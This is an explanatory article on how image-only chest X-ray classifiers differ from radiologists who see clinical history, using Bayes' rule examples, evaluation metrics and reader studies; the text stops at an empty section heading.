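# Image-only chest X-ray classifiers and the missing clinical context

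## What a chest X-ray classifier does and what a radiologist does

A chest X-ray classifier is a computer program that takes a chest radiograph and returns a probability for a condition such as pneumonia. Most published classifiers are image-only neural networks, which receive the radiograph but not the patient's symptoms, medical history, blood tests or earlier films. A radiologist, the doctor who interprets the image and writes a report on it, usually has at least some of this information, called clinical context.

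The chest radiograph is one of the most common examinations in radiology. Klein and Rosado-de-Christenson (2019), in *A Systematic Approach to Chest Radiographic Analysis*, describe it as typically the first imaging test for a patient with chest pain, breathlessness or a cough. Hospitals also take one after placing a tube or line, and before major surgery. Many diseases look alike on it, so clinical context can change the reading.

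### What the film shows

An X-ray machine sends a beam through the chest onto a detector, and the image records how much of the beam got through at each point. Teaching slides from the University of Michigan list five basic densities: air, fat, water or soft tissue, bone, and metal. Air looks darkest and metal whitest. According to Loyola University Chicago's *Densities in Chest X-Ray*, a healthy lung is about 99% air, so it looks dark. Most lung diseases replace air with something about as dense as water, so the affected part of the lung looks white.

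Many materials have roughly the density of water, which makes them hard to tell apart on an X-ray. Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference, lists fluid, pus, blood, cancer cells and, rarely, protein as materials that can fill the air spaces. Collapsed lung also turns white, because the air leaves and the remaining tissue packs into a smaller space.

The image is also flat, so structures at different depths in the chest overlap. Klein and Rosado-de-Christenson show the film of a 25-year-old woman with a vague white area over the lower right lung, where disease of the middle lobe would appear. The cause was a sunken breastbone, which was obvious from the side. A shallow breath can also imitate lung disease.

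Radiologists use lung volume and the edges of organs to narrow down the possibilities. Collapsed lung loses volume and can pull the heart towards it, whereas lung full of pus or fluid tends to keep its size. If a white area touches the heart, the border between them vanishes because both have the same density. Smithuis and van Delden, in *Chest X-Ray*, use this "silhouette sign" to work out whether a pneumonia lies at the front or the back of the left lung. Clues like these are better at locating an abnormality than at telling pus from blood.

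### Findings and diagnoses

A finding is something visible on the image. A diagnosis is the disease that best explains the findings together with the clinical context. The *Fleischner Society Glossary of Terms for Thoracic Imaging* (Bankier et al., 2024), the official vocabulary of a group of chest imaging specialists, makes a similar distinction. It marks certain words as "descriptors" to separate them from words that imply a diagnosis.

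"Opacity" is the least specific term and means any area whiter than its surroundings. "Consolidation" is slightly more specific and means that fluid or some other material has replaced the air in the lung's air sacs. Neither word gives a cause. "Atelectasis" (collapse of all or part of a lung) and "pneumothorax" (air in the space between the lung and the chest wall) are more specific because each names a physical state of the chest. A film can often show that state directly, though it may not show the cause. "Pulmonary oedema" (an excess of fluid in the lung) is more specific still because it names the material, which a film cannot identify by density. The radiologist infers oedema from the pattern, the size of the heart and the width of the vessels.

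Bankier and colleagues class pneumonia, an infection of the lung, as a diagnostic term. Pneumonia can produce an opacity, sometimes with a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), but many other conditions can do the same.

Some findings don't fit neatly on the scale. A radiologist can usually see a pneumothorax on an upright film but may miss it when the patient is lying down. Tension pneumothorax, the dangerous form, is ultimately a clinical diagnosis, even though it usually shows signs on the film.

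Public datasets mix names of visible findings with names of diseases. ChestX-ray14, a collection of 112,120 frontal films from the US National Institutes of Health, has fourteen labels, which include nodule and effusion alongside pneumonia and emphysema without distinguishing the two kinds. Another label is "infiltration", although the Fleischner glossary calls the related noun "infiltrate" obsolete. A panel of radiologists later re-examined about 30,000 of these films for a pneumonia-detection contest. According to *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, the resulting categories were "pneumonia-like lung opacity" and its absence, which are close to what a person can see.

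### From the request to the report

A radiologist's work starts with the request form, before the image. The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, last revised in 2025, calls for the referring doctor to give relevant signs and symptoms, and adds that a specific question can help. This short text is called the indication. *How to Read Your Chest X-ray Report*, a patient guide from two American radiology societies, gives a typical one: a 64-year-old man with a history of lung cancer and a new persistent cough. According to the Canadian Association of Radiologists' *CAR Standard for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* (2010), this context may allow the radiologist to offer a few likely explanations where the report might otherwise give a textbook list.

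The radiologist then reads the image in a fixed order so that nothing gets skipped. Klein and Rosado-de-Christenson begin with technical quality, checking whether the patient was straight, still and breathing in. They go on to tubes and lines, the chest wall, the heart and the structures around it, and then the lungs, airways, pleura and diaphragm. Smithuis and van Delden work outwards from the heart and take particular care over places where disease is easy to miss, such as the lung behind the heart.

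They also insist on comparing the new film with earlier ones. A lung mass that has not changed in many years is not lung cancer, but today's film alone cannot establish that. In one of their cases, the signs of heart failure are subtle on the new film alone but much more convincing when it is compared with the old one. The heart, already large, has grown slightly, the vessels are a little wider, and fluid has shifted the lower edge of the lungs.

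After the indication, a standard report lists the comparison films and the technique. The findings section describes what the radiologist saw, and the impression gives the most important findings, their possible causes and any advice on further tests. The American College of Radiology asks radiologists to give a specific diagnosis in the impression when possible and a differential diagnosis (a list of competing explanations) when appropriate. The Canadian Association of Radiologists goes further and discourages reports that describe findings without offering an opinion.

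A case in Brent Burbridge's textbook *Undergraduate Diagnostic Imaging Fundamentals* (2017) goes from clinical history to film to diagnosis. A 50-year-old man back from Cuba has a temperature of 39°C, a cough producing green sputum and a high white blood cell count. The film shows dense consolidation in the right upper and left lower lobes, with small effusions on both sides. Burbridge's interpretation is that this is most likely pneumonia if the patient has a fever. This patient does, and the diagnosis is community-acquired pneumonia. Without the fever, the argument for infection would have been weaker, even with an identical film.

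### From pixels to a probability

An image-only classifier has to get from the pixels to the label in one step. *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) is old by the field's standards, but its method is easy to follow, and later systems share its basic design.

The first step shrinks the film to 224 by 224 pixels, about 50,000 brightness values. These pass through a convolutional neural network of 121 layers. Each layer combines nearby values from the layer before, using adjustable numbers called weights, so that early layers respond to edges and textures and later ones to larger patterns. The last layer boils everything down to one number, z, which can be anything from very negative to very positive. A sigmoid function squeezes z into the range from 0 to 1:

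p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If z is 0, p is 0.5; if z is 2, p is about 0.88. The program reports p as the probability of pneumonia.

Before training, the weights are of no use for this task, and p is close to a guess. Training improves the weights using labels that software extracted from radiologists' written reports. For each film, a formula called cross-entropy gives a penalty of −log(p) if the label is positive and −log(1 − p) if it is negative. With a positive label, an output of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1 and an output of 0.1 gives 2.3, so confident mistakes are penalised heavily. After each small batch of films, an optimisation routine adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and it repeats this over the whole training set many times. The procedure uses only the images and their labels, not other information such as whether the patient had an infection.

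Because pneumonia labels are rare, Rajpurkar and colleagues weighted errors on positive films more heavily in training. If 1 film in 100 has the label, their formula counts an error on a positive film 99 times as heavily as one on a negative film. A perfectly trained network would then give a film with a true 1% chance of pneumonia an output of 50%. The weighting doesn't change how the network ranks patients, but its output has to be corrected before it can be used as a probability.

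Newer systems still take in an image and produce a set of probabilities, and what has mostly changed is the processing in between. Tran, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Unimodal and Vision-Language Representations in Latent Space*, start from two large networks that other groups had already trained, one on images alone and one on images paired with reports. These networks turn each examination into lists of 768 and 128 numbers, and only the layers on top need training. The second network can also take in earlier films, but Tran and colleagues gave it only the current examination.

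### Fourteen outputs side by side

A single-label model has one output for one condition. To cover all fourteen ChestX-ray14 labels, Rajpurkar and colleagues changed the network to output fourteen numbers, applied a separate sigmoid to each, and summed fourteen cross-entropies for the loss, this time without the extra weighting. The result is a multi-label model, which amounts to fourteen yes/no classifications of the same film.

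Such an output differs from a differential diagnosis. A film might score 0.7 for consolidation, 0.6 for pneumonia, 0.5 for oedema and 0.4 for atelectasis. These scores add up to 2.2, so they cannot be shares of one total. Consolidation and pneumonia are not rivals, because consolidation is a finding that pneumonia would explain, and the patient may well have both. Oedema and pneumonia are rival explanations for the same white area, but they can also coexist, and the output does not indicate which is the case. An explanation outside the list gets no score. For example, ChestX-ray14 has no label for bleeding into the lung, a standard cause of consolidation.

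The fourteen outputs share almost all of the network, so the classifier can learn during training which labels tend to occur together. Strick, Garcia Padilla and colleagues (2025), in *An Open-Source Reproduction and Enhancement of CheXNet for Chest X-ray Disease Classification*, counted 836 different combinations of labels in the dataset. But learning which labels occur together falls short of judging that oedema explains a particular opacity better than pneumonia does.

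### How to score a classifier

To turn a probability into a yes or no, someone has to choose a threshold above which it counts as positive. The table gives invented results for 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have pneumonia.

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model positive | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Model negative | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the model does not flag, here 810 of 900, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, here 80 of 170, or 47%, so more than half of the flagged patients do not have it. By Bayes' rule, this value is even lower when the disease is rarer.

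Plain accuracy is 89%, slightly below the 90% that a program would get by answering "no" every time. F1 and Cohen's kappa are two measures that address this problem. F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value and ignores the true negatives. It is the number of true positives divided by the sum of the true positives and half the errors, 80 / (80 + 55), or 0.59. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and researchers often use it to compare two readers when neither counts as the truth. In the table, the model and the diagnosis agree on 89% of patients, and they would agree on 76.4% by chance, given how often each is positive. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could be, (0.89 − 0.764) / (1 − 0.764), or 0.53.

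All of these numbers depend on the threshold. A lower threshold catches more pneumonia but raises more false alarms. Developers of multi-label models often set a separate threshold for each label. *PulmoSight-XAI* (2026), for example, uses the value that gives the highest average of sensitivity and specificity on a validation set. A score of 0.4 may therefore count as positive for one label and negative for another, which is one more reason not to rank the labels by score.

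AUROC does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition above a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Tran and colleagues report a mean AUROC of 0.840 over fourteen labels. AUROC is useful for comparing models, but I would not present it alone.

Strick and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.740 for pneumonia with an F1 of only 0.082. By the formula above, that F1 means the model made about 22 errors (missed cases plus false alarms) for every pneumonia it correctly flagged. A model can rank patients fairly well and still make poor yes/no decisions when a condition is rare, because even a small fraction of the patients without the condition can outnumber all those who have it.

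A model is well calibrated if, among patients who score around 0.3, about 30% have the condition. Halving every score would leave AUROC unchanged but ruin the calibration. The Brier score, a common measure that is sensitive to calibration, is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. It can make models of rare conditions look better than they are. *MIRROR* (2026) points out that a program that gives every patient the same probability p, equal to the prevalence, scores p(1 − p). If the prevalence is 1%, a program with no skill therefore scores 0.0099, which is close to a perfect 0.

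These measures apply in the same way to pneumothorax, which a film can often show directly, and to pneumonia, which a doctor infers partly from fever and cough. A good score does not measure how much the missing context would have changed the answer for a particular patient. Anyone who builds an image-only classifier or decides whether to rely on one therefore needs to know for which conditions and decisions a probability from the film alone is enough.

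## How much the patient's history should change the reading

Bayes' rule shows how much a fact such as a fever should change the probability of pneumonia when the film stays the same. It combines the probability of disease before anyone looks at the film (the pre-test probability) with how strongly the film's result points towards disease (the likelihood ratio). The patient's history can change both numbers.

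### One flag, three patients

The rule is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a disease are the probability of having it divided by the probability of not having it, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. *Diagnostic tests performance indices* gives the rule in this form:

post-test odds = pre-test odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a positive result is how many times more common that result is in patients with the disease than in patients without it, or sensitivity / (1 − specificity). For a negative result, it is (1 − sensitivity) / specificity. The post-test probability is the post-test odds divided by one plus those odds.

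Suppose a pneumonia classifier has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.80. (All numbers in this example are invented.) It flags 80% of films from patients with pneumonia and 20% of the others, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 4.

A patient without symptoms has a chest X-ray before surgery, with a pre-test probability of 5%, or odds of 0.053. The classifier's flag multiplies the odds by 4 to give 0.21, which raises the probability to 17%. For a patient with a fever and a cough, the pre-test probability is 30%, and the same flag raises the odds from 0.43 to 1.71 and the probability to 63%.

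An intubated patient, who has a breathing tube in the windpipe, also starts with a 30% probability of pneumonia. But many such patients have collapsed lung or oedema, which can look like pneumonia on an X-ray, so here the classifier flags half of the patients who don't have pneumonia. The specificity falls to 0.50 and the likelihood ratio to 1.6, so a flag raises the probability of pneumonia to 41%.

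| Patient | Pre-test probability | Specificity | Likelihood ratio of a flag | Probability after a flag | Probability after no flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well, before surgery | 5% | 0.80 | 4 | 17% | 1% |
| Fever and cough | 30% | 0.80 | 4 | 63% | 10% |
| Intubated | 30% | 0.50 | 1.6 | 41% | 15% |

The 46-point gap between the well patient and the feverish patient comes entirely from the pre-test probability, because the likelihood ratio is the same for both. The feverish and intubated patients have the same pre-test probability, so the 22-point gap between them comes entirely from the flag's lower likelihood ratio in the intubated patient. The absence of a flag is also less informative in the intubated patient, lowering the probability of pneumonia only by half.

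### Pre-test probabilities in real patients

Doctors can estimate a pre-test probability from bedside observations. In *External validation of risk scores and multivariate models*, Ebell, Merenstein and colleagues (2026) tested published pneumonia scores on 718 adults who came to American clinics with an acute cough. Only 29 of them (4%) had pneumonia.

The most accurate score came from a European project called GRACE. It gives one point each for breathlessness, crackles in the lungs, weakened breath sounds, a pulse above 100, a temperature above 37.8°C, a raised level of C-reactive protein (a blood marker of inflammation) and the absence of a runny nose. Among the 575 patients with a valid blood result, pneumonia was present in 0.7% of those with no points, 5.7% of those with one or two, and 33.3% of those with three or more. A flag with a likelihood ratio of 4 would raise these figures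 to about 3%, 19% and 67%. All these patients had a cough, so listing only "cough" as the indication would not have separated them by risk.

The 33.3% is uncertain because it is only 10 patients out of 30. Some patients also had no film, and a doctor's clinical diagnosis was enough to count as pneumonia. The doctor had probably relied on some of the same signs that earn points, which would make the score look more accurate than it is. In the original GRACE study, where all 2,820 patients had a film, the figure for the top group was 18%. The flag would raise that to 47%, still far above the 3% for patients with no points.

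The setting also matters. Among the older studies that Ebell and colleagues list, one found pneumonia in 2.6% of all adults with an acute cough in an emergency department. Another, which included only emergency patients whose doctor had ordered an X-ray on suspicion of pneumonia, found it in 38%. The invented flag would mean a 10% probability of pneumonia in the first group and 71% in the second. Part of that difference may come from how the studies defined pneumonia, but much of it is probably because doctors had already selected the patients in the second group.

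Differences of this size can change treatment. Ebell and colleagues use two thresholds from earlier research on outpatients. Further testing is generally not worthwhile when the probability of disease is below 10%, and treatment is generally worthwhile when it is above 40%. By these thresholds, the feverish patient's 63% would justify treatment, while the well patient's 17% would call for more tests.

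### Why the likelihood ratio changes

A test's sensitivity and specificity can differ between groups of patients, though they are commonly treated as fixed properties of the test. Ransohoff and Feinstein reported these differences in 1978, according to *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, and researchers now call them the spectrum effect. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* explains that sensitivity depends on how severe the disease is in patients who have it, and specificity depends on what else is wrong with patients who don't.

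Specificity falls in the intubated patient because intensive care patients without pneumonia often have white areas in their lungs for some other reason, which can cause false positives. Most people without pneumonia who have a film before surgery have clear lungs, so false positives are less likely. *Ventilator associated pneumonia and infection control* lists oedema from heart failure, oedema from other causes, lung collapse and lung bruising among the conditions that commonly look like pneumonia.

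The spectrum effect can also make a flag stronger evidence of disease. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, say that a test developed where a disease is common will typically have a lower sensitivity and a higher specificity where it is rare. The example above kept the specificity at 0.80 for the well patient to simplify the arithmetic. If it were really 0.95 in such patients, with the sensitivity unchanged, the likelihood ratio would be 16 and the flag would raise the probability of disease from 5% to 46%. A flag can therefore be informative even when the disease is rare, but judging how informative requires measuring the specificity in that kind of patient.

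Published accuracy figures for chest films vary widely, as this account would predict. The American Thoracic Society's guideline *Diagnosis and Management of Community-acquired Pneumonia* (2025) pools 11 studies of 939 patients that compared the film with CT, a cross-sectional X-ray scan that shows the lungs in far more detail. The film's median sensitivity was 70%, with a range of 16% to 94% across studies, and its median specificity was 55%, with a range of 0% to 94%. At the medians, a positive film has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6.

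However, all of these patients later had a CT scan for clinical reasons, and one such reason is a clear X-ray in a patient whose doctor still strongly suspects pneumonia. Selecting patients this way over-represents cases missed on X-ray. The guideline warns that the figures probably do not apply to everyone with suspected pneumonia, and it would be a mistake to use them in Bayes' rule for an ordinary patient with a cough.

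### What an image-only classifier learns

Let X be the X-ray, Y whether the patient has pneumonia, and C the clinical context. A doctor wants P(Y | X, C), the probability of pneumonia given both the X-ray and the context. An image-only classifier trains on X and Y alone, so it can only estimate P(Y | X).

The cross-entropy penalty is what drives it there. Take 100 training films that look alike, 40 of them with a positive label. If the network outputs the same p for all of them, the average penalty is

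−[0.4 log(p) + 0.6 log(1 − p)]

When 40% of similar-looking films have the label, the slope of the expected cross-entropy loss with respect to the output p is −0.4/p + 0.6/(1 − p), which is zero when p = 0.4. The best output is therefore the share of similar-looking films that have the label. This assumes plenty of data, a flexible enough network, no extra weighting of positive films, and labels that record the disease correctly.

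The law of total probability shows what happens to the context:

P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, c) × P(c | X)

The sum runs over every possible context c. The first factor is the probability of pneumonia that a fully informed reader would give for this film in context c. The second is how common context c is among patients whose films look like this one. The output is a weighted average of the probabilities for different kinds of patient.

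In the three-patient example, if the flag is the only information the film provides and the three groups are equally common among flagged films, the average probability is (17% + 63% + 41%) / 3, or about 40%. The classifier gives all three patients this figure, which is about right for the intubated patient, 23 points too high for the well patient and 23 points too low for the feverish one.

An ordinary calibration check would not detect the problem. About 40% of all films that score 40% come from patients with pneumonia, so the classifier is well calibrated overall. To find the error, the developer has to check calibration separately in each group, which requires knowing the patients' histories. Using the history to give each patient the right figure for their group, instead of giving everyone 40%, improves the Brier score among these flagged films from 0.241 to 0.206.

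More training films or a bigger network would bring the output closer to 40%, but neither would separate the well patient from the feverish one if their films look the same. This limit depends on the input. In practice it is hard to know when a classifier has reached it, because a better network may find differences that a worse one missed.

The average also depends on which patients the films come from. If 80% of flagged films came from well patients and 10% from each of the other groups, the correct output for the same film would be 24%. A classifier that is well calibrated in an intensive care hospital can therefore be badly calibrated in a clinic, even if it reads films equally well in both.

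A doctor could try to account for the history by combining each patient's own pre-test probability with the classifier's overall likelihood ratio. Suppose each of the three groups supplies 1,000 films. The classifier flags 520 of the 650 patients with pneumonia and 680 of the 2,350 without it, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.8. The probability of pneumonia is then 13% for the well patient and 54% for each of the others. The well patient's figure is now much closer to the true 17%, but the feverish and intubated patients still get the same figure, when the correct ones are 63% and 41%. Correcting the pre-test probability is worthwhile, but it doesn't remove the error from using one likelihood ratio for all three groups.

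### Context that shows on the film

Some clinical context is visible in the image, such as a breathing tube, and a network can learn to respond to it. In the formula, P(c | X) for the intubated group then rises to nearly 1 on films with a tube and falls to nearly 0 on films without one. The intubated patient correctly gets 41%. The other two patients still get their shared average, again about 40% if their groups are equally common. The outputs barely change here because 41% is close to that average. With other numbers, recognising the tube could change the output a great deal.

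A classifier can legitimately use a tube in the image if that helps it weigh an opacity correctly, but a classifier that responds to tubes and drains instead of the disease has learned a shortcut.

A chest X-ray doesn't show that a patient has a fever or a raised white cell count, or that the cough started three days ago. A network can only estimate these from other features that tend to accompany them. For instance, very ill patients are more likely to be X-rayed lying down, which changes how the chest looks.

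Such a guess helps on average but can increase the error for an unusual patient. Suppose a flagged film looks like those of well patients, so that there is an 80% chance it comes from the well group and a 20% chance it comes from the feverish group. The classifier's best output is then 0.8 × 17% + 0.2 × 63%, or about 26%. For a feverish patient with this film, the error grows from 23 points to 37, an error that a note of the fever on the request form would have removed.

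### When history adds nothing

For some questions, an image-only classifier loses nothing by not having the patient's history. In these cases, once the film X is known, learning the history C does not change the probability of the answer Y. Formally, Y is independent of C given X, so P(Y | X, c) = P(Y | X) for every c. The history may still be a good predictor of Y before anyone has seen the film.

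The patient's history should hardly change how a reader judges the position of a breathing tube. If the tip has gone too far, it sits in one of the two main airways and may leave the other lung without air. A difficult intubation might make this more likely, but on a clear film a reader can see both the tip and the place where the windpipe divides, which is enough to tell whether the tube is too deep. Suppose a film that shows the tip in the wrong place has a likelihood ratio of 1,000. A pre-test probability of 5% then becomes 98%, and one of 30% becomes 99.8%.

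How much the history matters depends on the quality of the film as well as the condition. A large pneumothorax is easy to see on an upright film, so the likelihood ratio is high and the history matters little. When the patient is lying down, the air is harder to see, so the likelihood ratio is lower and the history matters more. The same is true when wires or the spine hide the tip of a tube.

How much the history should change the reading also depends on how the developer words the question. For the same film, the history should barely affect the answer to "Is there an opacity in the right lower lung?" but can substantially change the answer to "Does this patient have pneumonia?"

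A rough way to measure the importance of history is to test how well it predicts the label without the film. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) did this with patients' earlier clinical notes and reports AUROCs for pneumonia of 0.550 and 0.581 in two sets of results, not much better than chance. Its classifiers used word counts from the notes, and their Brier score for pneumonia was only 0.3% better than assigning every patient the same probability.

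The GRACE score, which uses no film, did far better, with an AUROC of 0.81 in Ebell and colleagues' patients. But it uses today's temperature and breath sounds, which earlier notes cannot contain, and the two studies defined pneumonia differently. So the low figures are evidence that old notes, reduced to word counts, are little help in estimating the pre-test probability. They don't show whether the same notes would change the likelihood ratio. In the three-patient example, the pre-test probability is 30% whether the patient is feverish or intubated, but knowing which changes the post-test probability by 22 percentage points.

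### Diagnoses that need more than the film

The definitions of some diagnoses include facts that are not on the film. Under the American Thoracic Society's guideline, for example, the standard diagnosis of community-acquired pneumonia (pneumonia caught outside hospital) requires clinical signs and symptoms as well as confirmation on imaging. Imaging is necessary because symptoms alone cannot separate pneumonia from other chest infections. But an opacity in a person with no signs of illness does not meet the definition, however well someone reads the film.

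Identifying pneumonia in hospital can also depend on later films. *Criteria Confirmed* (Watkins, 2026) explains the rules that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses to count these infections. The imaging must show new or worsening signs of pneumonia that persist. Pneumonia clears slowly, whereas lung collapse and the effects of heart failure can disappear within days. Watkins recommends following the films for at least seven days where they are available.

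In two of the training examples, the lungs are clear on day 1 and white areas are developing on day 2. One patient still has them on day 8, which meets the imaging requirement, but the other patient's lungs are clear by day 5, which does not. The films from day 2 could be identical. If later films remain ambiguous, for example "infiltrate or atelectasis" every time, the classification depends on whether a physician documented antimicrobial treatment for pneumonia. These rules are for counting cases, and a doctor at the bedside can't wait a week to decide on treatment.

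#### Pneumonia on a ventilator

Ventilator-associated pneumonia is even harder to diagnose from a film alone. *Unravelling the complexity of ventilator-associated pneumonia* (Fally, Haseeb and colleagues, 2024) summarises the current international guidelines as requiring signs of respiratory infection and a new infiltrate in a patient who has been on a ventilator for at least 48 hours. Only the infiltrate is visible on the film, and showing that it is new requires an earlier film.

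Researchers do not agree on the details. Fally and colleagues reviewed 119 clinical trials and found that only 61 stated their diagnostic criteria, in 38 different combinations. Nearly all included an infiltrate and most included fever, but they differed on which other signs to count and how many a patient needed. A classifier trained on one trial's cases would learn a somewhat different definition of the disease from one trained on another's.

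Comparing chest X-rays with lung tissue gives some idea of how much the X-ray can contribute. *Ventilator associated pneumonia and infection control* describes an autopsy study by Wunderink and colleagues in which no radiographic sign had an accuracy above 68%. The best sign was the air bronchogram, in which air-filled airways show as dark branches against white lung. It correctly predicted 64% of the pneumonias. For comparison, the invented flag has an accuracy of 59% in the intubated patients and 80% in the other two groups.

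Clinical signs give only limited help in diagnosing pneumonia in ventilated patients, so giving a classifier the temperature and white cell count would not make the diagnosis easy. *A Narrative Review on the Approach to Antimicrobial Use in Ventilated Patients* considers the classic definition, which requires an infiltrate plus two of fever, a high white cell count and pus in the sputum. Measured against lung tissue and cultures, this definition has a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 75%. The resulting likelihood ratio of about 2.8 would raise a pre-test probability of 30% to 54%. Even lung tissue is an imperfect standard, because pathologists disagree about what counts as pneumonia under the microscope.

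A lung infection can also develop without visibly changing the film. In *25th International Symposium on Infections in the Critically Ill Patient*, Jean Chastre points out that doctors treat a new infiltrate as a prerequisite for diagnosis, yet most of the time there isn't one, because the infection stays within a part of the lung that was already abnormal.

The CDC leaves chest films out of its main method of counting complications in adults on ventilators. According to its *Ventilator-Associated Event (VAE)* (2026), there is no valid, reliable definition of ventilator-associated pneumonia, and findings on chest films do not identify it accurately. The first criterion is that a patient who was stable or improving then needs a sustained increase in oxygen or pressure from the ventilator. Further tiers add evidence of infection. The CDC intends this method for surveillance, not for managing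 patients, so leaving films out of it does not imply that doctors should stop taking them.

#### Acute respiratory distress syndrome

Acute respiratory distress syndrome is a sudden, widespread inflammation of the lungs that lets fluid leak into the air sacs. *A New Global Definition of Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome* (Matthay, Arabi and colleagues, 2024) requires opacities in both lungs that effusions, collapse or masses do not fully explain. The patient must also have low oxygen levels and a recent trigger, such as pneumonia, injury or shock. The breathing failure must begin or worsen within a week of the trigger or of new respiratory symptoms. Heart failure or excess fluid must not be the main cause of the breathing failure.

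Most of this is not in the image. The film may contain hints about the heart, but not the oxygen level or the date of an injury. Matthay and colleagues also acknowledge that readers often disagree about whether a film shows opacities in both lungs, so even the visible part of the definition is unreliable.

#### A clear film in an immunosuppressed patient

Pneumonia can be present even when the film looks normal. *Will the computer see you now?*, Gichoya and Borstelmann's account of a 2018 discussion of CheXNet, gives the example of a patient with a weakened immune system. Much of what makes an infected lung look white is the body's response to the infection, so the film may show little if the patient cannot mount that response. Gichoya and Borstelmann give no figure for how often this happens.

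In terms of Bayes' rule, the sensitivity has fallen. For a patient with a pre-test probability of 30% and no flag, the original sensitivity of 0.80 gives a 10% probability of pneumonia. If immunosuppression cut the sensitivity to 0.40, again an invented figure, the probability would drop only to 24%, and ruling out pneumonia based on the film would be unwise.

The usual clinical clues may be missing too. *The yield of chest X-ray or ultra-low-dose chest-CT in emergency department patients* notes that elderly and immunocompromised patients with pneumonia are less likely to develop a fever. The American Thoracic Society's guideline excludes immunocompromised patients because their pneumonia presents so differently. For these patients, a mention of a transplant or chemotherapy may be the most useful line on the request form, since it makes both a clear film and a normal temperature less reassuring.

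## What radiologists gain and lose when they are given the history

An ideal reader would combine the history with the film using Bayes' rule, but a radiologist combines them by judgement, and the history can also change what the radiologist notices. Knowing that a child has crackles at the base of the left lung may help a radiologist find a faint opacity there or lead them to report one that doesn't exist. Potchen and colleagues asked in the title of a 1979 study whether clinical history gives the reader of a chest film "direction or distraction".

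Researchers usually test the effect of clinical history by having the same radiologists read the same films twice, once with the history and once without. In most of these experiments, the radiologists did better with the history. In some it made no measurable difference, and in a few it led them to report abnormalities on normal films. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in which histories the researchers chose and what they counted as a correct reading.

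### What a better score can mean

In an invented example, a radiologist reads 100 films that show a faint nodule (a small round opacity) and 100 that don't. Without the history, the radiologist reports a nodule on 60 of the films that have one and 10 of those that don't. If the history raises the 60 to 75 and the 10 stays the same, detection has improved. If the 60 rises to 75 and the 10 rises to 25, the radiologist may only have lowered the threshold for reporting a nodule. Sensitivity is 75% in both cases, so readers can't distinguish them if an experiment reports only sensitivity.

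Researchers often ask readers to rate how confident they are that each film shows a nodule and calculate an AUROC from the ratings, because the AUROC stays the same if a reader merely becomes equally more willing to report nodules on every film.

A higher AUROC doesn't prove that the radiologist saw more on the film, because the history is also evidence. The GRACE score reached an AUROC of 0.81 for pneumonia without any film. A radiologist who sees the same opacity in two patients and writes "pneumonia" only for the one with a fever will name the cause correctly more often without having read either film better. This helps the patient, but in a different way from finding an opacity that would otherwise have been missed.

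Studies ordinarily measure the effect of earlier information by comparing a test read with it and without it. *New methods give better estimates of changes in diagnostic accuracy* (2006) proposes a fairer comparison, in which a simple rule or a statistical model adds the same information to the blind reading afterwards. In the worked example, readers interpreted ultrasound scans of women with breast symptoms, with or without the earlier mammogram. AUROC was 4.6% higher with the mammogram in view under the ordinary comparison, but the differences were much smaller under the fairer one. Most of the apparent gain therefore probably came from the information in the mammogram, and little from a better reading of the ultrasound. Experiments on chest films have mostly used the ordinary comparison.

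### Large gains from telling histories

In 1981, Doubilet and Herman reported one of the largest effects of giving readers the history. *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting* (Castillo, Steffens and colleagues, 2020) includes their experiment in its review of 20 studies. The experiment used seven chest films with eight subtle abnormalities. Readers found 38% of the abnormalities when the history was unrelated and 84% when it suggested them. They also reported nine false positives, all of them abnormalities that the history had suggested.

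Seven films is a very small sample. The abnormalities were hard to see, and the histories pointed towards them, so the gain of 46 percentage points is probably closer to the largest gain a history can produce than to the gain from an ordinary request form.

Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1986), in *Tentative diagnoses facilitate the detection of diverse lesions in chest radiographs*, tested whether a tentative diagnosis improves detection or only lowers the reader's threshold for reporting a lesion. They gave six readers a tentative diagnosis with each of 43 films. Correct diagnoses improved detection, while plausible but wrong ones produced very few false positives. A lower threshold alone should have produced many more. However, Castillo and colleagues excluded this experiment from their synthesis because they judged its outcome measures unreliable. In a 1988 experiment with 44 films,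 Berbaum's group found that a tentative diagnosis helped with complex lesions but not with simple nodules.

Chilcote (1990), in *Clinical history and visual assessment of diagnostic tests in radiology*, explains the benefit by comparing a radiograph with an ambiguous drawing. Many people see a vase in a well-known line drawing until someone tells them to look for two faces. The hint settles how they interpret the same lines, and Chilcote argues that a history does the same for an ambiguous shadow. The analogy also shows how a history could do harm, since a wrong hint can settle the interpretation just as firmly.

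Real histories have produced gains too. *Impact of clinical history on film interpretation* (Song et al., 1992) used radiographs of 109 patients, about half of them normal. Residents and qualified radiologists read them without the history and then, a month later, with the request form and the patient's chart. Their mean AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.84. *Paired receiver operating characteristic curves* (McNeil, 1983) reports a smaller rise for head CT scans, from 0.944 to 0.977. In both experiments the reading with the history came second, so practice or memory of the images could explain some of the gain.

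A request can also help radiologists know which question to answer. Castillo and colleagues describe a study by Cohen and Ellett of children's films taken after a feeding tube was placed. When the request included a question about the tube, 134 of 141 reports gave the position of its tip, compared with only 4 of 13 when it didn't. A radiologist who can see the tip may not mention it unless they know somebody needs the answer.

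### Films on which history made little difference

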